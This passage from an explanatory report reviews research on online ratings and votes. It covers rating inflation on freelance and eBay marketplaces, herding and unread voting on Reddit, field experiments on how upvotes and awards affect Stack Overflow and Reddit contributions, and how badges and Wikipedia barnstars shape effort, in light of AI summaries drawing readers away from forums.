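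To check whether the freelancers had improved, the researchers compared public ratings with private ones, which were less likely to drift. For ten months the site asked employers for both and showed the private ratings to nobody. During those months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave four or more stars in public.

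The written comments cover a longer period. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early comments to predict how many stars an employer gave from the wording of the comment, then applied it to later comments. The comments became somewhat warmer over the years, but the star ratings rose much faster. The researchers attribute more than half of the rise to employers lowering their standards, and this may be an underestimate if the comments became inflated too.

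One explanation for rising ratings is that employers are reluctant to harm freelancers. When most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating can cost someone work, so an employer who is considerate, or who wants to avoid an angry email, gives five. This makes four-star ratings rarer and more damaging, and the next employer is even less willing to give one.

After the ten months, the site began publishing averages of the formerly private ratings, in batches, so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The ratings immediately started to rise, at a rate that would bring the average to the maximum in about seven years. The tone of the comments barely changed. Anonymity did not prevent inflation, because employers knew that a low score would still hurt the freelancer.

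Filippas and colleagues expect ratings to be less inflated when the rater has a less personal relationship with whoever is being rated, as when diners rate restaurants on Yelp. So inflation is probably a bigger problem in ratings of freelancers, drivers and hosts than in ratings of the noodle restaurant that Ana reviewed.

### Silence as bad news

Some dissatisfied customers leave no rating. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied this using eBay's internal data on nearly two million sellers and more than 15 million sales from 2011 to 2014, when sellers could no longer retaliate with negative ratings. The average seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller had 100%. Even a score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth. Buyers complained to eBay's customer service three times as often as they left negative ratings.

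Nosko and Tadelis proposed a measure that counts silence against the seller:

effective percent positive = 100 × positive ratings ÷ all sales

Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales. The first has 80 positive ratings and one negative, and the second has 50 positive ratings and no negatives. On eBay's usual percentage, which counts only rated sales, the second seller scores higher, 100 to 98.8. On the effective percentage, which counts all sales, the first seller scores higher, 80 to 50. Across eBay, the effective percentage averaged 64 and varied far more between sellers than the usual one did, so it could distinguish sellers whose public records looked the same.

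People who bought from a seller with a higher effective percentage were also more likely to buy on eBay again. Since these buyers might have differed in other ways, eBay ran an experiment that showed a random sample of buyers search results favouring such sellers. The buyers in this sample were significantly more likely to come back than those who saw the ordinary results.

Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay not to publish the measure, because sellers who knew that silence counted against them would pester silent buyers for praise, and silence would then be a less reliable sign of dissatisfaction. With its automatic ratings, eBay instead treats silence as a sign of satisfaction.

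Missing reviews may distort ratings more than fear of retaliation does. In an experiment at Airbnb, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues offered some guests a coupon for leaving a review, and these guests reported worse experiences than reviewers in the comparison group. In another experiment, they made retaliation impossible and found that it had caused less bias than the lack of an incentive to review. It is also hard for buyers to know how many sales a seller's record must include before they can rely on it, and *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) describes that number as an open question.

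### How one early vote can change a score

Votes on posts and comments avoid some of these problems. Reddit users downvote comments anonymously and rarely care whether the author will lose business. However, voters can usually see how others have voted, and this influences them.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured this influence on a news discussion site they were not allowed to name, which resembled Reddit according to MIT News. From 101,281 comments posted over five months, they randomly selected some to receive either one upvote or one downvote as soon as they appeared, and left the rest alone.

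The next person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than someone who saw an untreated comment. Comments given the artificial upvote had final scores 25% higher on average. The artificial downvote attracted some further downvotes but had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, information technology or general news.

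The extra upvote changed some voters' opinions rather than only attracting more generous voters, according to Taylor (2013) in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post on his own website. The researchers followed the same users over time and found little sign that different kinds of people turned up to vote, but the same groups of users voted more favourably.

Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar experiment with posts on Reddit. Over five months they randomly gave an upvote, a downvote or no vote to 93,019 new posts, according to Sieff's *Your (social media) votes matter* (2017). Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that posts given an upvote had an average final score of about 32, 11% higher than posts given no vote, while a downvote lowered the average by 5.2%. One upvote therefore raised a post's score by roughly three points on average.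 Reddit's voters apparently did not correct unfair downvotes as fully as users of the unnamed site had.

As a partial remedy, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for a set period since 2013. Tausczik and Cupani studied this feature in 68 communities for programmers and data scientists in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*. Hiding the score stops people from voting to match it, but a comment's place on the page can still show how others voted.

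### Good posts that nobody noticed

New posts on Reddit need somebody to look at them before anyone else has, but few people do. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) examined a year of browsing records from 309 Reddit users and found that only about 2% of page loads involved switching to a list of the newest posts. On nearly all other page loads, users saw what earlier voters had already pushed up. They were about four times as likely to click or vote on the top post in a list as on the tenth.

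Students of Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that links they had posted on Reddit got little attention, then became popular when someone else posted them later. Gilbert investigated and found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. His data came from a community for pictures, where reposting is easy, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

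In *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, Olson (2015) counted every post from August 2014 and found that about 52% ended with no net upvotes. This is close to Gilbert's figure, but it covers all posts, and many of the ignored ones may have deserved no better. Gilbert's figure is more troubling because later voters liked the same links that earlier voters had passed over.

Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, told Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, that a link that catches on only at the third attempt is "not necessarily bad". He argued that Reddit exists for its readers, not for the people who submit links, and that truly remarkable material gets through. This is a reasonable defence of the front page, where readers see the link eventually. But it doesn't make karma a good measure of contributors, because the person who found the link gets almost nothing,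 while the one who reposts it at a better hour or with a catchier title gets thousands of points.

### Voting without reading

The 309 Reddit users in Glenski and colleagues' study installed a browser extension that recorded every click, page load and vote they made on the site while logged in, from August 2015 to July 2016. They voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73%) they had not first opened the post's content or its comments. Among those who voted at all, 31% opened either one before less than a fifth of their votes, and only 17% did so before at least four-fifths. For about half of the participants, votes made up less than 1% of their recorded activity.

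The participants volunteered through posts on Reddit, so they may not be typical. Some may also have read an article elsewhere before seeing it on Reddit, and the extension could not detect this. Even so, a post's score probably depends heavily on its headline.

The 73% figure applies only to posts, and the same users cast several times as many votes on comments. A comment has no separate headline, and its text normally appears in full beside the voting buttons, so voters have at least had it on screen. Comment karma is probably better evidence of what someone writes than post karma, although an early upvote can inflate both.

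### When many careless votes are good enough

Careless votes can still be useful if there are enough of them. Suppose voters choose independently between two posts, and each picks the better one 55% of the time. A single vote is barely better than a coin toss, but chance errors largely average out over many votes, and with 1,001 votes the better post almost always wins.

More votes don't make the result more accurate when voters make the same mistake. Suppose the better of two posts has the duller headline. Of the 73% of voters who see only the headlines, 40% choose the better post, and of the 27% who read both posts, 70% choose it. The better post gets about 48% of the votes overall (0.73 × 40% + 0.27 × 70%), so additional votes make the worse post more likely to win.

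| Number of votes | Chance that the better post wins: independent voters, each right 55% of the time | Chance that the better post wins: 73% vote on the headline alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 48% |
| 101 | 84% | 35% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 11% |

If later voters copy earlier ones, which is known as herding, a thousand votes may contain little more information than the first twenty. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* illustrates this with an experiment in which people could see which songs earlier listeners had liked. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. A high score in such a system is fair evidence that something isn't terrible, but weak evidence that it is better than the items ranked near it.

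In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) estimated the quality of posts on Reddit and Hacker News, a similar site for technology news, from how their votes accumulated over time. Popularity reflected quality more closely than expected. But these quality estimates also come from votes, so if voters judge a post by its headline, the method will count a good headline as quality. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against concerns about herding than against concerns that people vote without reading.

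Any estimate of what a forum loses to AI summaries should therefore account for the fact that not every voter read carefully before summaries existed. Someone who upvotes headlines while scrolling through Reddit can keep doing so even if many other people read summaries instead. Votes on comments are more at risk because people have to open the discussion to cast them. A forum could keep most of its votes on posts while losing many of the votes from people who had the text in front of them.

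## Whether votes and an audience make people contribute

Fewer votes will lead to fewer posts on a forum only if votes are part of why people write. To test whether they are, researchers have given out votes at random and watched what the recipients did next. Simply comparing users with many votes to users with few wouldn't show whether votes motivate people, because people who write well get more votes and may also enjoy writing more.

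Besides voting, readers also reply, and contributors usually know or assume that others have read them even when nobody reacts. People who read only an AI summary neither vote nor reply, and the contributor may never learn that they exist. It therefore matters whether people keep writing because of votes, replies or the knowledge that others read them.

### One upvote on an answer

Between August 2023 and January 2024, Jiang collected answers that Stack Overflow users had posted three days earlier, leaving out any that had been deleted or had a score below zero. Jiang then gave a random half of the 12,182 authors one anonymous upvote each. Jiang had first answered enough programming questions to earn the right to vote, and cast every vote by hand between midnight and five in the morning.

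Within three weeks, 30.5% of the users who received the extra upvote had posted another answer, compared with 26.1% of those who didn't. Adjusted for the day of sampling and the month each user registered, the difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 16% of the rate without the upvote. It was still 4.2 points after four months, by which time the other users would have caught up if the upvote had only made people post sooner. The two groups' later answers were about equally long, and askers accepted them about equally often.

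Users who received an upvote were also more likely to upvote something themselves within three weeks. The share who did so was 37% in the comparison group and 2.7 percentage points higher among recipients. When a site loses a vote, it may therefore lose some further votes as well as some answers.

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of an upvote and the 10 points that come with it, because an upvote on an answer changes little else. Stack Overflow's front page orders questions by their latest post, answer or comment, so the extra vote hardly affected how many people saw the answer. The site sends no email about upvotes, and users who received one were no more likely than others to log in at least once.

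### Recognition and privileges

Those points could matter to people in two ways. Someone who contributes for recognition, status or the satisfaction of helping has a social motive. Someone who contributes to gain privileges, access, money or a job has an instrumental motive. To separate the two, Jiang uses a model in which a user posts another answer if this sum is above zero:

γ × 10 × (expected upvotes) + φ × (expected new privileges) − c + chance

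Here γ is how much the user values a reputation point for its own sake, φ is how much they value a privilege, and c is the effort of writing an answer. The last term covers everything that varies from day to day, such as how busy the user is.

Users don't know how many upvotes their next answer will get, so they estimate it from experience. In the model they begin with a guess, which two numbers k and θ describe. After n answers that received S upvotes in total, they expect the next answer to receive

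θ(k + S) ÷ (nθ + 1) upvotes.

If k and θ are both 1, a user whose only answer got no upvotes expects 0.5 upvotes on the next one, and one extra upvote doubles this to 1. A user with nine answers and four upvotes also expects 0.5, but an extra upvote raises this only to 0.6. An upvote should therefore have the largest effect on people who have written few answers. The results only partly fit this prediction. The effect was 9% of the baseline for users with more than 10 past answers and 23% for those with five to 10, but it was 16% for those with one or two, who should have responded most.

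Privilege thresholds make it possible to distinguish the desire for privileges from other motives for answering. An upvote is worth 10 points, and users gain privileges at 75 and 100 points. An upvote that takes a user from 70 to 80 points unlocks the first privilege but leaves them 20 points short of the next, so another answer is unlikely to unlock anything soon. An upvote that takes a user from 87 to 97 leaves them one upvote away from a new privilege. If people answered only for privileges, the upvote would discourage the first user from answering again and encourage the second.

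In the experiment, the upvote raised answering by 4.2 points among users it pushed over a privilege threshold and by 5.5 points among those it brought within 10 reputation points of one. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so privileges can't be the main reason these people answer.

Jiang then fitted the model to the share of people who answered in each group and simulated what would happen if users stopped caring about one of the two rewards. The number of people who post another answer fell to 26% of the baseline without the social motive and to 84% without the instrumental motive.

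### How far to trust the 26%

In this model, the social motive includes status, altruism and the pleasure of helping, all tied to reputation points. The model doesn't separately account for a programmer who likes explaining things and would do so without votes. The 26% figure therefore describes users who no longer value reputation for any reason, which is a more drastic change than a site hiding its vote counts.

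The figure is also an extrapolation, because the experiment gave people one extra upvote, while the simulation removes the value of all upvotes. The extrapolation depends on the model's assumption that how much users value points follows a log-normal distribution, in which nobody dislikes points and a few people may value them very highly.

The fitted values imply that only about one user in five values points enough for 0.8 upvotes, about the average past score in the sample, to outweigh the effort of answering. Most of the others hardly value points at all. This helps explain why, in another simulation, halving the chance of an upvote reduced the number of contributors by only 8% in the short run. People who care a great deal about points will still answer for half as many, and the change doesn't affect people who weren't answering for points. The loss grows faster as votes become scarcer,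 and it is somewhat larger once users have adjusted their expectations.

In the model, even users who valued neither points nor privileges would sometimes answer, because of the chance term. With the fitted effort cost of 2.84, 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.84), or 5.5%, of them would answer within three weeks. That is about a fifth of the baseline, so most of the answering that remains when the simulation removes the social motive comes from the chance term, not from people working towards privileges.

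The estimate of the average value of privileges is imprecise, at −19.6 on the model's logarithmic scale with a standard error of 10. The comparison around the thresholds independently supports the conclusion that recognition matters more than privileges, but it doesn't support the exact percentages.

### Answering to get hired

The privileges that come with a high Stack Overflow score are a fairly weak reward. A job is a stronger one, and a high score might impress an employer. *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (Xu, Nian and Cabral, 2020) followed users before and after they found a new job. Activity that can raise a user's reputation fell by 23.7%, while other activity fell by 7.4%. A new job leaves less free time, which should reduce both kinds of activity. The difference of about 16 percentage points suggests that some users had been answering partly to impress employers.

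These 1,301 users were unusual. All had access to Stack Overflow's own recruitment service, and according to Jiang they had written an average of 256 answers each, compared with 18 in Jiang's own sample. Stack Overflow had closed the recruitment service by the time of Jiang's experiment, which may be one reason instrumental motives look so weak there.

Programmers who publish free software show a similar pattern. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, studied about 22,900 developers and found that those who moved for a job were more active while they were looking for it. The increase came from work on projects that made them more visible and in programming languages that employers value.

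This motive could last for a while after ordinary readers leave, since an employer can check a score without reading the answers behind it. But the score is useful to the employer only if competent people still vote.

### When an upvote also brings a reply

Upvoting a question on Stack Overflow has a larger effect than upvoting an answer, because the site then ranks the question higher and somebody is more likely to answer it. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the vote itself from the effect of the reply.

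From June to October 2022, the researchers' script picked new questions at random four times a day. It gave some one anonymous upvote within six hours of posting, gave others that upvote and a second one two hours later, and gave the rest none. The final sample contains 22,856 users, each with one question. The researchers recorded the last of their four-week results about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

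Of the users who received one or two extra upvotes, 28.8% asked another question within four weeks, compared with 27.1% of those who received none, a relative increase of 6.3%. The share who answered somebody else's question was 18.4%, compared with 16.3%, a relative increase of 12.9%. The increase in answering is more surprising, since a programmer whose problem has been solved has no practical reason to stay and solve other people's.

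The second upvote had no measurable effect beyond that of the first. It may still have had a small effect, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three percentage points or more between one upvote and two, and the first upvote's effect was smaller than that.

The researchers could not analyse about a third of the questions, mostly because someone had deleted them, and fewer were missing from the group with two upvotes. Under the worst assumptions about the missing users, the combined effect of one or two upvotes could be slightly negative for asking and for answering when each is considered separately. The effect of a single upvote stays positive for both, at about one percentage point or more.

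To see how much replies contributed to the upvote's effect, Wachs and colleagues looked at the 18,564 users whose questions had no answer when the experiment reached them. An upvote raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points and the chance of asking again by 2.7 points. For the extra answers to explain the whole 2.7-point increase, each would have to make its recipient 34 points more likely to ask again. But in the comparison group, users who got an answer were only about 7 points more likely to ask again than those who didn't.

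| | Asking another question | Answering someone else's question |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an upvote | 2.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Effect each extra answer would need to have, if upvotes worked only by attracting answers | 34 points | 29 points |
| Observed difference between untreated users who got an answer and those who didn't | 7 points | 19 points |
| Largest share of the upvote's effect that answers can explain | 20% | 65% |

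So the vote seems to be the main thing that gets people to ask again, and replies may be a large part of what gets them to help others. The 20% and 65% are upper limits, because people who get answers probably differ in other ways from people who don't. They may ask clearer questions or care more about the site. The 65% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 98%.

Upvotes had no detectable effect on users whose questions already had an answer, as one would expect if the reply is important. But with only 4,292 such users, the researchers could rule out only effects above five points, about twice the size of those they found elsewhere.

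Wachs and colleagues suggest that people who get help might start helping because they want to pass on the favour, begin to see themselves as members of a community, or get used to visiting the site when they come back to read the answer. The researchers favour community membership or habit, because the effect on answering was still visible after twelve weeks and the effect on asking was not.

It is not clear that a reply changes people's behaviour for longer than a vote does. The twelve-week figures count everyone who has posted at any time since the upvote, so a gap that opened in the first month can persist in them even if nothing changed afterwards. In a separate check on weeks five to eight, among users whose questions were unanswered at the start, upvotes no longer had a detectable effect on answering, but an effect on asking remained, at 1.4 points.

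### Awards and downvotes on Reddit

Reddit users can also give each other awards, which cost the giver money and appear publicly on the post. Burtch, He and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, gave anonymous Gold awards to the posts of 905 randomly chosen users over two months. Recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often, and newcomers responded most. Recipients' later posts also resembled the awarded ones more closely, so they seem to have taken the award as a sign of what to write.

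A newer experiment did not find the same increase. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) followed 2,442 fairly inexperienced Reddit users between April 2025 and January 2026. Most received a one-dollar award and a short message from an account that either looked human or was identified as a bot. The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or integrity, or said the post had won a lottery. Over the next 12 hours, none of the eight kinds of award made people post more than the comparison group, who received nothing.

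Lottery awards from the bot appeared to make people post less. That result may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. The Gold awards were anonymous, while the newer ones came with a message from a stranger, which some recipients may have read as an invitation to chat. Oda and colleagues also had only about 270 users in each group, and how much Reddit users post varies enormously from day to day. The awards may also have lost value. Reddit removed them in September 2023, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), and later brought some back in a more commercial form.

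The awards did prompt many recipients to write back privately and thank the giver, significantly more often when the giver's account looked human. Recipients were also more likely to answer a human who praised their logic or integrity than one who said the award was random. Oda and colleagues speculate that low-effort signals such as upvotes and awards may be losing their effect as people grow more suspicious of automated accounts, while direct contact keeps its value. They can't test this with their data because they didn't run the same experiment in earlier years.

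The marketing researchers Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days and found that people wrote more after being downvoted, which suggests that they don't write only for approval. Dolan (2026) reports the study in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*

People who write provocative comments may attract more downvotes and also post more, so the researchers needed to compare losses of equal size. They used the fact that people pay most attention to the first digit of a number. A two-point fall in karma from 101 to 99 looks worse than one from 102 to 100. Users who suffered the more noticeable loss became more likely to post again. They stayed in the communities that had downvoted them, and Fong told Dolan that they tended to post more until their karma returned to its earlier level.

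This is good evidence that some people care about their karma. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave without readers, because users can repair their karma only if others are there to upvote their next comment. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* also notes that the researchers looked only at votes. Hostile replies that arrived with the downvotes may therefore have provoked some of the extra posting.

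Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2023), in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, found that reviewers on a restaurant review site were more likely to stay if they received negative feedback than if they received none. Being ignored may discourage a reviewer more than being disliked, since a downvote at least shows that somebody noticed. But reviews that get no feedback may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being about restaurants that few people look up.

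### Losing readers on Wikipedia

The best evidence on whether audience size affects contributions comes from October 2005, when the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China. People in Taiwan, Hong Kong and other places outside the block could still write for the Chinese-language edition, but they had lost many of their readers.

Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied Chinese Wikipedia after the Chinese government blocked it in mainland China. They found that the contributors who still had access reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. The standard theory of public goods predicts the reverse, because people in a smaller group can rely less on others to do the work. Zhang and Zhu conclude that contributors get a social benefit from writing that grows with the size of the group, and that the block reduced this benefit.

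Wikipedia has no upvotes or karma, so the decline can't have come from a loss of votes. The study is therefore especially relevant to AI summaries, which also separate writers from the people who benefit from their work. But the block removed fellow editors as well as readers. The remaining editors had fewer people to discuss an article with, fewer new articles to improve and fewer corrections to respond to. Some of the 42.8% decline may reflect the loss of fellow editors rather than the loss of an audience.

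Growth seems to have the opposite effect. Jiang cites work by Wang and colleagues (2019) on a large review site, where growth in the number of users led people to write more and better reviews. New users also vote and reply, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of being read either.

One piece of evidence from Stack Overflow suggests that having readers isn't enough to keep people contributing. In the comparison group of the experiment by Wachs and colleagues, people whose questions were never answered were no more likely to come back if many people had viewed the question. In the half where views grew most, 23.5% asked another question, compared with 25.8% in the other half. But people who ask questions want a solution, and many views without an answer may only discourage them. Someone who has written an encyclopedia article or a careful restaurant review has more reason to be pleased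 that people are reading it.

### Why no study isolates being read

Each of these studies changed more than one thing at a time.

| Study | What changed for contributors | What changed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang | One more vote on an answer | Reputation points, and the distance to the next privilege |
| Wachs and colleagues | One or two more votes on a question | Reputation points, a higher ranking and more replies |
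| Burtch and colleagues | An anonymous award | A mark on the post that everyone could see |
| Oda and colleagues | An award from a named account | A visible mark and a personal message |
| Deolankar, Fong and Sriram | A noticeable loss of karma | A sign that people had read a comment and disliked it |
| Zhang and Zhu | Fewer readers | Fewer fellow editors, and so less discussion |

The evidence is strongest for votes, because researchers can create an account and cast one, but they can't stop the public from reading a post. The company that runs a site could hide randomly chosen contributions from everyone, but those contributions would then get no votes or replies either. If the company faked the votes and replies, contributors would believe they still had an audience. A cleaner design would let everyone read and react as usual and randomly vary whether contributors see how many readers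 they had. That would measure the value of knowing about an audience, although contributors who saw no number would probably still assume somebody was reading.

Ethics also limit what experiments can test. Oda and colleagues ran their experiment without the recipients' consent, and wrote that collecting more data would be hard to justify because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone. An experiment that secretly took away people's readers would be harder to defend.

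Such an experiment would also have to run for a long time, because contributors take time to notice that fewer people are voting. Jiang's formula for expected upvotes gives a rough idea of how long. In the earlier example, two users each expect 0.5 upvotes from their next answer, one having written a single answer and the other nine. If all votes stopped, the newcomer's expectation would halve to 0.25 after two more answers, and the experienced user's after ten. If expected votes matter as much as the model assumes, a forum that lost its voters would lose newcomers first, while its regular contributors would carry on for some time.

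## Badges and ranks: how status awards differ from vote totals

Users can earn karma only when other people vote for them, but a site can keep awarding some badges when nobody votes. A score such as karma changes a little with every reaction and has no end point. A user either has a badge or doesn't, and a rank is one of a series of badges, each harder to get than the last. If readers leave, the effect on a badge depends on whether users earn it through readers' votes, their own activity, or a decision by staff or other users.

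| Award | What earns it | Could it continue if nobody voted? |
|---|---|---|
| Great Question (Stack Overflow) | A question with a score of at least 100 | No |
| Editor (Stack Overflow) | A first edit | Yes |
| Electorate (Stack Overflow) | Casting 600 votes on questions | No, because it rewards voting itself |
| Barnstar (Wikipedia) | Another editor's decision | Yes |
| Elite (Yelp) | The decision of Yelp's council | Yes, with less evidence of who writes well |
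| Vine Voice (Amazon) | An invitation from Amazon | Yes, with less evidence of who writes well |

Users earn the Electorate badge by voting on other people's posts, even if nobody ever votes for theirs. Vine Voice is Amazon's programme for customers who write many good reviews. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, describe Vine Voice and Yelp Elite as depending on a continued supply of reviews that others find useful. Without votes, Amazon and Yelp could still choose people for these programmes, but they would have to judge the reviews themselves.

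### Why people work harder near a threshold

*Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models how the prospect of a badge changes what people do. In the model, each user has a preferred mix of activities, including asking, answering, voting and everything they do away from the site. They can depart from this mix, with a penalty that rises with the square of the departure. After each action, they have a small chance of leaving the site for good, so a distant badge is worth less to them than one they are close to earning.

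A simplified version has only two activities, voting and everything else. Let p be the share of actions that the user would spend on voting if there were no badge, x the share they actually choose, and θ the chance that they are still around for the next action. If the departure costs 2(x − p)², the best choice is

x = p + θ × (value of being one vote closer − value of the current position) ÷ 4.

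The user therefore votes more than they naturally would, in proportion to how much one more vote is worth. A long way from the threshold, another vote barely changes the chance of ever getting the badge. Close to it, each vote matters more. Suppose that p is 10%, that the user has a 1% chance of leaving after each action, and that the badge is worth 10 units on the scale that measures the cost. Working backwards from the badge gives these results:

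| Votes still needed | Share of actions spent on voting |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 24% |
| None (badge earned) | 10% |

In the full model, users make time for the extra votes partly by doing less of other things on the site and partly by spending less time elsewhere.

Anderson and colleagues compared these predictions with Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010. They looked at Electorate and at Civic Duty, a badge for casting 300 votes on questions or answers. Users could see how many votes they still needed. Voting rose substantially in the days before users earned a badge, then almost immediately fell back to near its usual level. Users asked and answered about as much as before, so they were doing more on the site overall. But those approaching Electorate, which counts only votes on questions, voted less on answers.

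Badges that reward users for voting may be a poor way for a forum to replace votes it has lost, because the quality of the extra votes is doubtful. Anderson and colleagues found that users voted significantly more favourably on questions before they received the Electorate badge than afterwards. Some may have been upvoting whatever questions they saw to reach the 600 votes it requires.

### How many people chase badges

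Part of the rise before a badge is a statistical illusion, according to Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*. Take someone who doesn't care about badges and votes 5 times on quiet days and 25 times on busy ones, with equally many of each. Their average is 15 votes a day. But five-sixths of their votes fall on busy days, so their 600th vote probably does too. On the day they earn the badge they will have cast 21.7 votes on average, and a graph centred on that day will show a peak. Hoernle and colleagues prove that for a high threshold the expected number of votes on the day of the award is

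average + variance ÷ average,

which here is 15 + 100 ÷ 15.

To separate real changes from this illusion, they fitted a model to the voting of 6,916 users who earned Electorate between January 2017 and April 2019. About 21% of these users responded strongly, voting far more before the award and close to zero afterwards. About 42% didn't change their behaviour, and the rest were in between. The illusion can't explain all of the earlier findings, because it produces a spike on the day of the award and not a rise over the preceding weeks. It also shouldn't affect the shift from votes on answers to votes on questions, which Anderson and colleagues confirmed by counting actions instead of days.

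Hoernle and colleagues also surveyed 70 Stack Overflow users. Of these, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, and 50% said they wanted to raise their reputation score. The respondents had clicked on an advertisement and received $10 each, so the percentages are rough. But like the model, they suggest that badges motivate a minority.

That minority may still matter a great deal to a forum, because a few people cast a large share of the votes. Holders of the Electorate badge were 0.18% of everyone who voted on Stack Overflow, yet they had cast 38.4% of all votes. If a fifth of them stop voting once they have the badge, the site could lose many more votes than if the same number of typical voters stopped.

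### What happens after the award

In the threshold model, a badge stops motivating people once they have it. *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* (Goes, Guo and Lin, 2016) found this pattern on a large question-and-answer site with a series of ranks. People contributed more before reaching a rank and significantly less afterwards, and the effect became smaller with each higher rank.

Users of this site got points when the person who had asked a question accepted their answer. The *Online Companion for Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* reports that, in a group of 994 users approaching the first rank, users began to slow down before they had received enough points to reach it. They were probably counting on points from answers that were still waiting for a decision. A rank like this depends on people coming back to accept answers, even if the site has no votes.

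A similar slump may explain a result from BoardGameGeek, a site for board game fans. Paridar, Ameri and Honka (2023), in *More, Faster, and Better?*, studied ten years of activity by 16,801 of its users. People wrote more, and at greater length, in the days after other users liked their posts or tipped them in the site's virtual currency. They wrote less after receiving a badge or a payment from the site itself. The badge thresholds are widely spaced, with five reviews needed for the first and 45 more for the second, so someone who has just earned the first is a long way from the next. The study measured only the effect of rewards from the previous three days and would miss any extra effort people made on the way to a badge.

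In the model of Anderson and colleagues, a site gets the most activity from surprisingly high badge thresholds. In one simulation, a user who would take only about five actions of a certain kind without a badge was most motivated by a threshold of 75. Two badges for the same activity worked best when they were equally valuable and evenly spaced. In *Game for Brainstorm*, a study of knowledge sharing, a badge system raised the quantity and quality of contributions, but a wide variety of badges discouraged people from sharing more.

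### Fixed standards and competitions

Stack Overflow gives its Electorate badge to everyone who meets a fixed standard, whereas Amazon and Yahoo Answers have rewarded contributors who outranked others. *Incentives, Gamification, and Game Theory* (Easley and Ghosh, 2016) compares these designs in a model where people choose whether to take part and how hard to try. If a fixed standard is too high, nobody tries to meet it. A badge for the top ten contributors avoids this problem, because if nobody else took part, even a small effort would win one. A badge for the top 1% doesn't offer the same guarantee, because 1% of a group of 20 is less than one person.

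The difference between awards with a fixed threshold and awards based on rank would matter more on a forum that was losing voters. The Great Question badge would still require a score of 100, so it would become harder to earn and might stop motivating anyone. A list of the ten users with the most upvotes would still have ten places, so people would still have a reason to compete, but a place on the list would become a weaker sign of how good their posts were.

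### Awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's awards show the effect of recognition more clearly than Stack Overflow votes do, because they bring no points or privileges and don't move anyone's work up a page. They also come as a surprise, so people can't work towards them.

In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2016) gave a purely symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia. The award raised retention by roughly 20%, according to Wachs and colleagues. If 35 of every 100 newcomers would have stayed anyway, about 42 would stay with the award. The effect was still there a year later. Nearly all the newcomers wrote under pseudonyms in a community they had just joined, so the award could hardly have helped their careers.

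Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) gave barnstars to a random selection of the most productive 1% of Wikipedia's editors. A barnstar is an informal award that any editor can give to another by posting a picture of a star and a few words of thanks on the recipient's page. Wachs and colleagues report that productivity rose by 60%, an effect that persisted over 90 days. Restivo and van de Rijt later repeated the experiment with editors at several levels of activity. Paridar and colleagues note that only the most productive editors did significantly more after receiving a barnstar.

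These effects look larger than those of the upvote experiments on Stack Overflow, but they measure different things. The 20% refers to how many newcomers remained and the 60% to how much work established editors did. The later barnstar experiment suggests that a site couldn't get 60% more work out of everybody by handing out stars. Still, people did more after these awards, while on other sites they did less after reaching a threshold. This may be because the Wikipedia editors hadn't been working towards an award, so they could see that somebody had noticed their work without feeling that they had finished.

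### What a badge tells a reader

A badge helps readers if good reviewers are more likely to have it than bad ones. Badges for activity often fail this test. Stack Overflow's Electorate badge shows that someone has voted on 600 questions, but not that they read them. Yelp vets Elite members every year, so their badge should be more informative, and Luca found that Seattle diners react more strongly to ratings from Elite reviewers.

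Yelp could also use the badge when it calculates a restaurant's rating. Weijia Dai, Ginger Jin, Jungmin Lee and Michael Luca, in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings* (2018), developed a method that accounts for differences in how strict and how accurate reviewers are. The method gives more weight to recent reviews and to those by Elite reviewers, whose ratings are more precise.

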